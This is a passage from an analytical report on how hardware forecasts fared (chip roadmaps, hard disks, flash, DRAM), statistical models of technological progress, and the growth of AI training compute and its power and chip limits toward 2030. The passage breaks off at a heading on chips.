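The same organisation was too cautious about how quickly circuits would shrink. Its 1999 edition scheduled the 130-nanometre node for 2002 and the 100-nanometre node for 2005. According to Semiconductor Digest, manufacturers reached 130 nanometres a year early, and the 2001 edition brought the 100-nanometre node forward to 2003.

Some longer forecasts also held up. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) projected 114 million transistors per square millimetre for large processors in 2022. NVIDIA's H100, released that year, has 80 billion transistors on a chip of at most 858 square millimetres, or at least 93 million per square millimetre, which is less than a fifth below the projection. But the same edition projected gates 4.5 nanometres long by 2022, about a quarter of their actual length at the 3-nanometre node. Density depends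 on the spacing of transistors and wires, so it could keep rising after gates had almost stopped shrinking.

Results for memory were mixed. The 2007 roadmap projected that SRAM would take up 0.026 square micrometres per bit in 2021, including the surrounding circuits. TSMC's and Intel's latest processes reached that density, equivalent to about 38 megabits per square millimetre, about four years late. The roadmap also implied that DRAM density would grow 26 percent a year up to 2022, far above the recent rate of 7 percent.

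Forecasts of density may have been more accurate because companies organised their work around them. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes how memory makers knew when customers would expect the next size of chip and what they had to do to keep up, while computer designers could plan products years ahead around parts that did not exist yet (Brooks). Shared targets and enough money can bring a new process node to market on time, but they do not reduce the current that leaks through transistors.

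### Disk forecasts after the slowdown

In *After Hard Drives*, Kryder and Kim (2009) compared 13 new memory technologies with the hard disk to see which might replace it by 2020. They assumed that disk density would keep growing by about 40 percent a year. At that rate, a 2.5-inch drive with two platters would hold about 40 terabytes in 2020 and cost about $40.

By 2014, the forecast of 20 terabytes per platter by 2020 was already unrealistic. The Register's *Kryder's law craps out* reports that ordinary 2.5-inch drives then held 500 gigabytes per platter, so reaching 20 terabytes in six years would have taken growth of 85 percent a year. In 2024, the best 2.5-inch drives still held only 1 terabyte per platter, a twentieth of the forecast for 2020. Storage also cost almost 20 times the forecast price of $1 a terabyte. Physics World's *Hot time for hard disks* gives a price of just under 2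 cents a gigabyte at a time when the largest disks held 20 terabytes.

Kryder and Kim were still right in their main conclusion, that disks would remain cheaper per terabyte than any competitor. But they were also too pessimistic about flash. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (Zyga, 2009) reports that they expected flash to reach technical limits before 2020. Manufacturers instead began to stack flash cells. The two errors partly cancelled out. Flash cost nearly ten times as much per gigabyte as disk in 2009, and four to five times as much in 2025.

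Forecasters went on expecting fast growth after the slowdown of 2010:

| Forecast | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kryder and Kim, 2009 | 20 terabytes per 2.5-inch platter in 2020 | 1 terabyte in 2024 |
| Storage industry consortium, 2014 | 10 terabits per square inch and 100-terabyte drives by 2025 | 2.1 terabits per square inch in 2025; 44-terabyte drives in 2026 |
| IEEE, 2024 | 40-terabyte drives in 2025, 60 in 2028 | 40 terabytes in 2026; Seagate plans 60 for 2029 or 2030 |

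The consortium's roadmap assumed 30 percent growth a year, according to AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* (2014). The trend had already been broken for four years, so the consortium was counting on it to resume. Rosenthal (2016) calculates in *The medium term prospects for long term* that disk storage in 2014 cost more than seven times what it would have on the old trend.

The engineering association IEEE was more cautious and did not expect 100-terabyte drives until 2037, according to Slashdot's *60TB Hard Drives Arriving in 2028, According To Industry Roadmap*. The predicted date moved back by 12 years in the ten years between the two roadmaps. The IEEE targets in the last row come from IT Brew's *IEEE roadmap predicts 60-terabyte hard drives by 2028* (2024).

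The restart depended on heat-assisted recording (HAMR), whose arrival was repeatedly predicted too early. A 2008 Seagate roadmap, shown in Rosenthal (2016), had HAMR replacing the existing method in 2009 and another method replacing HAMR in 2013. In 2013 Seagate projected HAMR drives for 2014 and Western Digital for 2016, according to Rosenthal (2013). Enterprise Storage Forum's *Why Hard Drives Are Here to Stay (For Now)* later gave an estimate of 2018. Seagate shipped the drives commercially in 2024. These forecasts affected decisions about other technology. Shingled recording required changes to the file systems and disk drivers of every operating system, and in 2013 Rosenthal asked why anyone would make that effort if HAMR was only a year away.

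### Ends announced too early

| Date of forecast | Predicted limit | What got around it |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Conventional lithography works only down to the 65-nanometre node | Printing through water; several exposures per layer |
| 2001 | Flat transistors become increasingly hard to use from 2007 | New gate materials, then FinFETs |
| After 2005 | Disk growth reaches an "absolute limit" in two to three years | Perpendicular magnetization, later HAMR |
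| 2007 | Flash and SRAM reach "definite limits" within several years | Stacking for flash; further shrinking for SRAM |
| 2011 | The multicore era ends by 2014 and Moore's law within three to five years | Server and GPU work that splits into many pieces |

The 2001 and 2007 forecasts come from the ITRS, and the 2011 forecast comes from the dark silicon study. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* quotes the disk forecast from a researcher named Zhu. Zhu was wrong about an absolute limit, since disks now hold about 20 times as much per square inch as in 2005, but the slowdown of 2010 came within a few years of the forecast.

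The industry planned to move lithography to shorter-wavelength (157-nanometre) light and then to extreme ultraviolet light or electron beams, according to Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*. Manufacturers never used 157-nanometre light in production. Instead, they improved the older method and used it down to the first 7-nanometre processes. Few of the 1999 roadmap's "red bricks", problems with no known manufacturable solution, had disappeared by 2001, though the contributors had pushed some back by a year or more.

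Flash cells reached a size limit, but density still grew more than the 2007 roadmap projected. Flat cells stopped shrinking at about 15 nanometres, roughly the size the roadmap projected for 2017 or 2018. The roadmap projected further shrinking to 8.9 nanometres and a density of about 5,500 gigabits per square inch in 2022. At the same pace, density would have reached 11,000 by 2025. The densest flash of 2025 stored 18,600 gigabits per square inch, with cells that had not shrunk further.

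Brooks declared Moore's law over after fifty years, wrongly believing that engineers had reached the limit of miniaturization. The argument compares a bit to a pile of sand. A computer only has to tell whether the pile is there, so engineers can keep halving it until a single grain is left. Transistors have not reached that limit, because each still takes up an enormous number of atoms. Brooks was closer to the truth about density, whose growth has slowed, though later and for other reasons.

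In most of these cases, the forecasters correctly saw that a particular technique was nearing its limit but underestimated the alternatives, several of which engineers were already developing. FinFETs, for instance, appear in the 2001 roadmap itself. The clock-frequency plateau is different because the limit has already taken effect, and more than twenty years of work on alternatives have not removed it. So although the failed predictions give good reason to doubt that transistor density will stop increasing soon, they give little reason to expect faster clocks.

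A warning of a slowdown can be right even if earlier warnings were wrong. In slides from 2002, Kahng predicted that DRAM would shrink more slowly and added "so we have said before". Growth in DRAM capacity fell by half a few years later.

### An optimist's grades after four years

Few forecasters check their own past predictions. Veedrac did so in 2025, four years after arguing that computing had plenty of room to grow.

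| Claim in 2021 | Veedrac's view in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Transistor density has been surprisingly robust | Below trend; the evidence favours those who think Moore's law is in trouble |
| DRAM is expensive and no longer scaling | Too pessimistic: density still doubles about once a decade |
| The industry roadmap allows years of further shrinking | Partly delayed: a spacing target of 8 nanometres moved from 2028 to 2033 |
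| Memory has great potential for growth | Still true in principle, but most of the new memory types have gone quiet |
| Trends stop suddenly, because of physical limits | Unclear: DRAM slowed suddenly but did not stop |
| Stacking can multiply density | Too early to judge |

The slowdown in SRAM was the worst surprise, and Veedrac regretted not foreseeing how important it would become. AI chip performance had grown so fast through specialised designs that Veedrac could no longer tell how much of the growth came from better transistors.

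The roadmap's delayed target may or may not indicate a plateau. According to the roadmap, better packaging and techniques such as backside power have made finer spacing less urgent, though this explanation may only be a way to avoid calling the delay a plateau. Veedrac thought it was impossible to tell whether it is one.

The most useful lesson is Veedrac's conclusion that new nanotechnologies have a very poor record and that the most ordinary solution usually wins. In 2021 there were about ten candidates for a new kind of memory, and Veedrac assumed that with so many, one would probably succeed. None has, and 3D XPoint, the best known, has been discontinued. The most promising route now is 3D DRAM, which rearranges an existing product. This record is a reason to doubt the prospects of tunnelling transistors and the other new switches that would most directly get clock speeds rising again.

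### Is growth exponential over a century?

Statisticians can test growth models on many series at once, which avoids picking only the memorable hits and misses. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, analysed six series covering storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without cost. Five of them begin in the nineteenth century. The researchers fitted

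y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time and the other letters are constants. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time keeps shrinking. It was significantly negative in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected a constant exponential rate in every case. Growth had sped up.

A negative λ implies infinite performance on a definite date, so the curve must eventually fail. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted about as well, and Kurzweil's proposal, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, was a close third. The curves nearly coincide over the historical data but then diverge widely, and Nagy and colleagues warned that perhaps none of them will predict the future.

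Their result offers little support for the idea that CPU improvement will resume. The calculation series runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, so it measures how often people have replaced one technology with a better one, not how often a stalled technology recovers. The data also stop by 2006, just after clock speeds stalled and before disk improvement slowed. And because the researchers kept only record-breaking values, a plateau would appear as missing data points rather than a flat line.

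### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how wrong a simple extrapolation is likely to be. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant μ, negative if the cost is falling, plus a random shock n with standard deviation K. Shocks in this model are permanent. If a flood raises prices one year, the next year's forecast starts from the higher price, whereas a forecast from an ordinary trend line would return to the old path.

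To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and multiplies it by τ. The variance of the error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from accumulated shocks, and the second from misestimating μ, which adds more error with every year of the forecast. Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts as if from past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with the horizon, as the formula predicts, but were larger than predicted because good and bad years each tend to come in runs. Allowing for these runs roughly doubles the variance.

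Hard disks make a good test. Farmer and Lafond's disk data cover 20 years, or 19 yearly changes, with μ = −0.58 and K = 0.32. This drift means that the cost fell by 44 percent a year. Suppose that someone had used these values in 2012 to forecast the price in 2025:

forecast change in y = 13 × (−0.58) = −7.54

standard error = 0.32 × √(13 + 13²/19) = 1.50

The forecast change of −7.54 is a 1,900-fold fall in price. According to IBM's figures, the price fell by 13 percent a year, a change of −1.81, or about sixfold. The forecast missed by 5.73, or 3.8 standard errors. Clustering raises the standard error to 2.0, which widens the 95 percent range to between a 33-fold fall and a fall of more than 100,000-fold. The actual fall was still outside this range, and correcting for inflation would not change this.

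Farmer and Lafond did not model breaks in trends, but the errors they measured include the effect of past breaks, and they judged breaks too small and rare to ruin the method. That may be true of their sample as a whole, which is mostly chemicals whose costs fall by a few percent a year. Only four of the 53 technologies are classed as hardware. When costs fall by 44 percent a year, a break causes much larger forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond also found signs that progress tends to be slower than forecast over horizons longer than 11 years.

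Another common method predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced instead of from time, but it would probably not have helped much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that in most cases the two methods err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

### How a restart would look, and how rare it is

Farmer and Lafond's work also gives a rough way to recognise when faster growth has resumed. They found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year. The standard deviation of the yearly change in the logarithm, K, is about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the average yearly change. Disk density grew 8.5 percent a year on average, which gives a K of about 0.08. Its 18 percent growth in 2025 was one standard deviation above average, which is within normal variation. The relation comes from cost data, so it is only approximate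 for density and speed.

If d is the difference between the new and old yearly changes in the logarithm, the number of years before a faster pace stands out by two standard deviations is about

1.9 × (2K/d)²

where the factor of 1.9 allows for clustering. The restart rates below are arbitrary but would mark a clear change:

| Series | Slow since about | Years by 2026 | Recent growth per year | A restart might be | Years needed to confirm it |
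|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock frequency | 2004 | 22 | under 2% | 10% | 2 |
| Single-thread performance | 2011, after a first slowdown in 2004 | 15 | 5–10% | 20% | 3 |
| Disk density | 2010 | 16 | 8.5% | 18% | 7 |
| DRAM density | 2010, after slowdowns in 1998 and 2006 | 16 | 7% | 20% | 3 |

For the two CPU series, several manufacturers would also have to show the gain, because a single company can improve faster for a while by catching up with its competitors' clock frequencies, as Apple did. SRAM and logic density are excluded because they slowed too recently.

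None of these four series has returned to its old rate. Hardware trends have sped up before, as single-core performance did in 1986 and disk density did around 2000, but they were already growing at a healthy rate. Grochowski (2003) links changes in the pace of disk improvement to the adoption of new technologies. Flash is the best example of a technology escaping a physical limit, but manufacturers switched to stacking cells before density had stalled for long.

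Four cases are too few to estimate how often fast growth resumes after a slowdown. Clock frequency and single-thread performance also share a cause, so they hardly count as separate cases. Clock frequency, disks and DRAM have had a combined 54 years of slow growth without a confirmed return to fast growth. By a standard rule, if an event has not happened in n tries, the upper limit of its probability is about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Treating each year as a try gives an upper limit of 5.6 percent a year, or more than 40 percent over a decade. The true probability could also be close to zero.

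Disks may show the first confirmed recovery. If HAMR keeps density growing by 18 percent a year, the recovery should be distinguishable from noise by about 2031.

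## Records of AI training runs: how compute grew while CPUs stalled

Between 2012 and 2025, the computation used in record AI training runs grew about a billionfold, while the best CPU cores became perhaps two to four times as fast. Researchers estimated the growth in training computation from records of individual runs, many of which the developers described only in part.

### Counting the operations in a training run

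To train a neural network, a computer shows it examples and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little each time. For a language model, the examples consist of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Therefore

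training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the calculation includes just the active parameters.

If a developer keeps the size of the model or its data secret, researchers can start from the hardware instead:

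training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50 percent for large runs, partly because the chips have to wait for each other. An H100 GPU peaks at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so if a company trains a model on 30,000 of them for 45 days at 40 percent utilisation, the run takes 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

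OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applied both methods to AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Its developers trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards. Counting operations gives 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the hardware method gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ if utilisation was 33 percent. OpenAI considered its estimates correct to within a factor of two or three.

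Neither method accounts for the number format. A company that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can roughly double its FLOP count with the same chips in the same time.

The totals also cover only the final training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that experiments and failed attempts bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Compute for final runs and compute for experiments can move in opposite directions. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, while its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

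### Estimates for undisclosed models

Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by how reliable the information is. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains the labels:

| Label | Typical basis | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Technical details from the developer | Within a factor of 3 |
| Likely | A detailed leak, an engineer's remarks or the size of a data centre | Within a factor of 10 |
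| Speculative | Comparison with similar models | Within a factor of 31 |

Epoch AI cites OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative entry, because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the training duration. The central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and an error of up to a factor of 31 either way would put the true value between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. However, the "speculative" label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so the compute estimate may be more precise than this range suggests.

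When not even leaks are available, researchers can estimate a model's training compute from its test results. They plot scores against compute for models whose compute is known, fit a curve, and read off how much compute a model with a given score probably needed. Epoch AI tested this on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The worst estimate it lists, for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high. The method fails for models that reason at length before answering, because the extra computing they do in use raises their scores. In a 2025 list of 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI gave no compute figure for eight.

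These errors distort growth rates much less than they distort individual entries. Suppose training compute really grew fivefold a year for six years, but the estimate for the last model is three times too high. The measured rate would be 5 × 3^(1/6), or sixfold a year. A tenfold overestimate would raise it to 7.3-fold. Mistakes that affect all models equally, such as assuming too high a utilisation throughout, cancel out.

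### From Moore's law to fivefold growth

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of training compute for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. Until 2010, training compute grew 48 percent a year, doubling every 21 months. Single cores improved at a similar rate in their best period, 52 percent a year, which suggests that researchers mostly used whatever computers they had and relied on better hardware for more compute. After 2010, the doubling time fell to about six months.

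| Estimate | Models covered | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| OpenAI | Well-known large results | 2012–2018 | over 10-fold | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone systems of regular scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3-fold | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at release | 2018–2024 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
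| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Five largest language models at release | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

OpenAI's rate is now only of historical interest. It was based on 15 systems, ending with AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and it used most of its compute to generate those games. In 2021, the researcher Alex Lyzhov started from the same outlier and found that growth seemed to have stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute. Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to small samples that mixed ordinary systems with a few unusually large ones.

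If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used almost 70,000 times as much compute as it did. OpenAI did not predict that the trend would continue that long, but thought it could last several more years before cost eventually limited it.

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as much data. It left out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master and still found that growth at the frontier had slowed around 2018. Until then, researchers may have been scaling up to the limit of the hardware they could easily get, whereas larger runs needed purpose-built clusters. Language models later went through a similar phase, starting small and growing very fast until they caught up with the largest AI systems in about mid-2020. Training compute for the ten largest language models at each date grew about tenfold a year on average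 from 2017 to 2024, but only about fivefold a year after they had caught up.

According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, increasing four- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI released the model in July 2025. Developers have probably trained larger models since but haven't published enough for a firm estimate.

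Even the Grok 4 compute figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates, partly from vague public statements by xAI, that the run took 246 million H100-hours. At the chip's peak 16-bit speed, that would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the compute figure and the hours estimate together imply a utilisation of 57 percent, above the usual range. Either one of the two is somewhat off, or xAI did part of the training with 8-bit numbers.

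Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and the record grew by a factor of 4.3 a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. The trend of fivefold growth a year is based on the five largest models at each date, so it need not match the growth between two record holders. Still, the comparison suggests that the true rate is more likely a little under five than over it.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

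For large models released since 2018, Epoch AI split the growth into its parts:

| Part | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

Because the parts multiply, each one's share of the growth is calculated from logarithms. For chip speed, the share is ln 1.41 / (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41). Multiplying the three rates gives 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack data on at least one part. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3-fold a year. Utilisation also rose, by perhaps 10 percent a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

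Since 2020, training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4 times as long each year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in training compute by 1.4 leaves about 3.6-fold growth from more and faster chips. If each chip still becomes 1.41 times as fast each year, the number of chips per run must have grown about 2.5-fold a year. This estimate mixes rates from two periods, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that the number of chips matters more among the very largest models.

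Using so many chips required research as well as money. Usually, each chip processes different examples, and the chips then combine their adjustments to the parameters. According to OpenAI, most researchers used one to eight GPUs until 2014, and large runs used 10 to 100 from 2014 to 2016, when adding more brought little benefit. Researchers then learned to train with much larger batches of examples between adjustments, which gave each chip more to do between exchanges with the others.

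A single H100 would need 28,000 years to complete Grok 4's training run. Training clusters have grown so much that they can now finish older runs quickly. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train. By late 2025, a Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could have trained about 70 models of that size in the same time, according to Lee's (2025) *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

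Epoch AI tracks data centres with satellite images and permits, which provides a check that doesn't depend on what developers say about their models. It found that the computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Training runs are also lengthening 1.4-fold a year, so training compute could grow 4.6-fold a year if companies keep using the same share of their largest site for training.

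### Checking the growth against spending

A faster chip usually costs more, so the split into chips, speed and time doesn't show how much of the growth was technical progress. For that, the relevant equation is

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar

Epoch AI reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that AI chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth.

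The match is less impressive than it looks. The price-performance rate covers only the years since 2023, training compute is measured from 2020, and Epoch AI gives no dates for the cost rate. The price-performance rate also corrects for shorter number formats, while the FLOP counts do not. Researchers often calculate a run's cost and compute from the same number of chip-hours, so the two sides of the equation will agree even if that number is wrong.

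Older figures for cost and price-performance fit the growth in compute less well. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of large training runs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. They counted only electricity and the value the chips lost during training, at a rate of 28 percent in the first year. By this method GPT-4 cost $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost $800 million. On the measure they used, computing power per dollar rose 1.38-fold a year, which implies that compute grew 2.4 × 1.38 = 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI found 4.2-fold growth for roughly the same years. Most of the gap probably comes from the number format, because the 1.38-fold rate is for 32-bit arithmetic and AI companies were moving to 16-bit numbers and matrix units. Using Bergal's rate of 58 percent a year for that kind of arithmetic raises the implied growth to 3.8-fold.

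Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train, 12 times as much as GPT-4, and used 24 times as much compute. Higher spending therefore accounts for most of the increase in compute. A dollar also bought about twice as many operations as it had 28 months earlier, a gain of 33 percent a year.

Company finances support the same conclusion and don't depend on chip-hours. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These sums include the cost of running models for customers, so they show that enough money was available for the training runs, but not how much was spent on them.

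### Scientific supercomputers on steady budgets

Performance growth slowed in large machines whose owners didn't increase their spending so fast. The TOP500 list, published twice a year, ranks the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers by their speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The Next Platform reported in 2019 that the performance of the slowest machine on the list grew exponentially until June 2008 and then clearly more slowly. Growth in the combined performance of all 500 slowed in the same way in June 2013.

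Erich Strohmaier, a co-author of the list, attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Some observers at first blamed the recession, but growth stayed slow after the economy recovered. Companies own most of the machines near the bottom of the list. When new processors offered less for the money, these companies delayed buying or bought smaller systems. National laboratories dominate the top. Their yearly budgets are fairly steady, so they saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines. By 2013 they could not extend the time between purchases any further, and the average age of a listed system had risen from under eight months to more than 15.

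The five-year delay at the top is evidence that money can make up for slower chips. The laboratories kept up the old growth by spending more on each machine, until their steady yearly budgets no longer allowed it. GPUs may also have helped, but scientific centres could still buy them after 2013, and growth stayed slow until at least 2019.

AI companies could keep spending more on hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that each year the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold, their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, and their power use doubled. Performance per dollar therefore grew only 32 percent a year (2.5 divided by 1.9). With constant budgets, performance would have doubled every two and a half years instead of every nine months. The largest of these machines in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts.

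The limit on heat also applied to AI clusters. Performance per watt improved only 1.34-fold a year, and the owners bought more chips and paid for the electricity to run them.

Spending explains only part of the contrast with the TOP500. AI training works with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so it also gained from short number formats and matrix units that add little to a machine's score in the TOP500, which ranks 64-bit performance. A fairer test would compare AI and scientific machines using the same number format and the same budget.

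### What a CPU trend line from 2012 would have missed

Four comparisons give different splits between money and hardware. Hardware here includes shorter number formats, except in the top row.

| Comparison | Growth in compute per year | Share from spending | Share from hardware | Growth per year at constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2026 rates for cost and price-performance | 5.2-fold | 76% | 24% | 49% |
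| GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 3.9-fold | 79% | 21% | 33% |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2.5-fold | 70% | 30% | 32% |
| Large training runs, about 2016–2024 | 4.2-fold | 61% | 39% | 75% |

Spending thus accounts for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and better hardware accounts for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* likewise attributes most of the growth since 2010 to increased spending. Part of the spending paid for longer runs on chips that the companies would have owned anyway, so their hardware purchases could grow slightly more slowly than training costs.

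At constant spending, training compute would have grown by about 30 to 75 percent a year. That is still faster than CPU cores have improved since 2004, and comparable to their earlier rate of 52 percent a year.

In 2012 Preshing measured single-thread growth of 21 percent a year. Suppose that someone had used that rate to predict how much larger a record training run would be in mid-2025 than AlexNet's. The answer would have been about 11 times. A return to 52 percent a year would have made it about 200 times. The actual factor was about a billion, and the figures for AlexNet and Grok 4 show where it came from:

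| | AlexNet (2012) | Grok 4 (2025) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 264 | 246 million | 930,000-fold |
| FLOP per GPU-hour | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 1,100-fold |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 billion-fold |

The trend line would have underestimated the improvement in chips by a factor of about 90, because it described CPU cores and training had moved to GPUs. The far larger error, a factor of 930,000, would have come from expecting researchers to keep training on two chips for less than a week, and predicting the H100's speed exactly would not have reduced it.

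## Models of future training compute

Because training compute has grown mainly through more chips and longer runs, its future growth depends mostly on electricity, factories, money and time, and only partly on faster chips.

### The 2030 feasibility study

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by the end of the decade. The largest runs then used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and growing fourfold a year for six more years would take them to 2 × 10²⁹. Epoch AI separately estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data one company could obtain for a single run, and how much unavoidable delays inside the hardware would limit the run's size. It gave each uncertain input low, middle and high values and drew combinations at random. It also linked some inputs, so that draws with fast growth in chip production tended to include fast growth in power supply.

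| Limit | What one run could use in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Up to about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

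An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one NVIDIA H100 GPU. The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that larger runs would be limited first by power and then by chips. It left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed for the cluster.

Training compute has since grown faster than the study assumed. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in spring 2029.

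### Electricity

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs 1,700 watts, including its share of the CPUs, network and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double the work done per joule, and runs to last three times as long:

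27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 gigawatts

Even aluminium smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, rarely need much more than one gigawatt. But a company can spread a training run over several sites, because the sites only have to exchange adjustments to the model after each batch of examples. The study projected that AI data centres in the US would have about 30 gigawatts in 2030. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and used 80 percent of it for one run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

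Capacity has grown much faster than this. AI data centres worldwide had reached about 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If half of that was in the US, the country was already halfway to the 2030 figure. The comparison is rough because the two estimates may count cooling and other overheads differently.

The highest power capacity at any single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts when it held the record for computing capacity in spring 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the same growth rate, the power record would pass 5 gigawatts in early 2028, so the study's range for a single site now looks conservative.

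A later forecast covers the power of the largest run directly. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the power industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, expects that run to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. The calculation is

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Epoch AI expects training compute to grow four- to fivefold a year. Leading AI chips have become 40 percent more efficient each year, and a broader set of GPUs 26 percent. Run length should grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year, because companies want to try new methods sooner. With middling values, the power needed for a run grows by a factor of 4.5 / (1.4 × 1.15), or 2.8, a year. The published range is 2.2 to 2.9, starting from runs that use somewhat more than 100 megawatts. S&P Global reports an intermediate figure of 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028.

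The forecast does not test whether utilities can supply this much power. It also assumes companies will respond to a limit on run length by building larger clusters. If they let compute grow more slowly instead, the largest run will need less power than forecast.

Power plants cost much less than the chips they supply. According to the 2024 study, a gas plant costs $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with equipment to capture its carbon dioxide. The generating capacity for one H100 therefore costs $1,500 to $4,000, while the chip itself costs about $30,000. However, new transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants in the US have recently waited five years to connect to the grid.

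Companies' announcements are a poor guide to how much power they will use and when. EPRI warned in 2026 that announced data-centre capacity shows which projects are planned or under way and should not be read as a forecast of peak demand. OpenAI's Stargate project, for example, is expected to exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

### Chips

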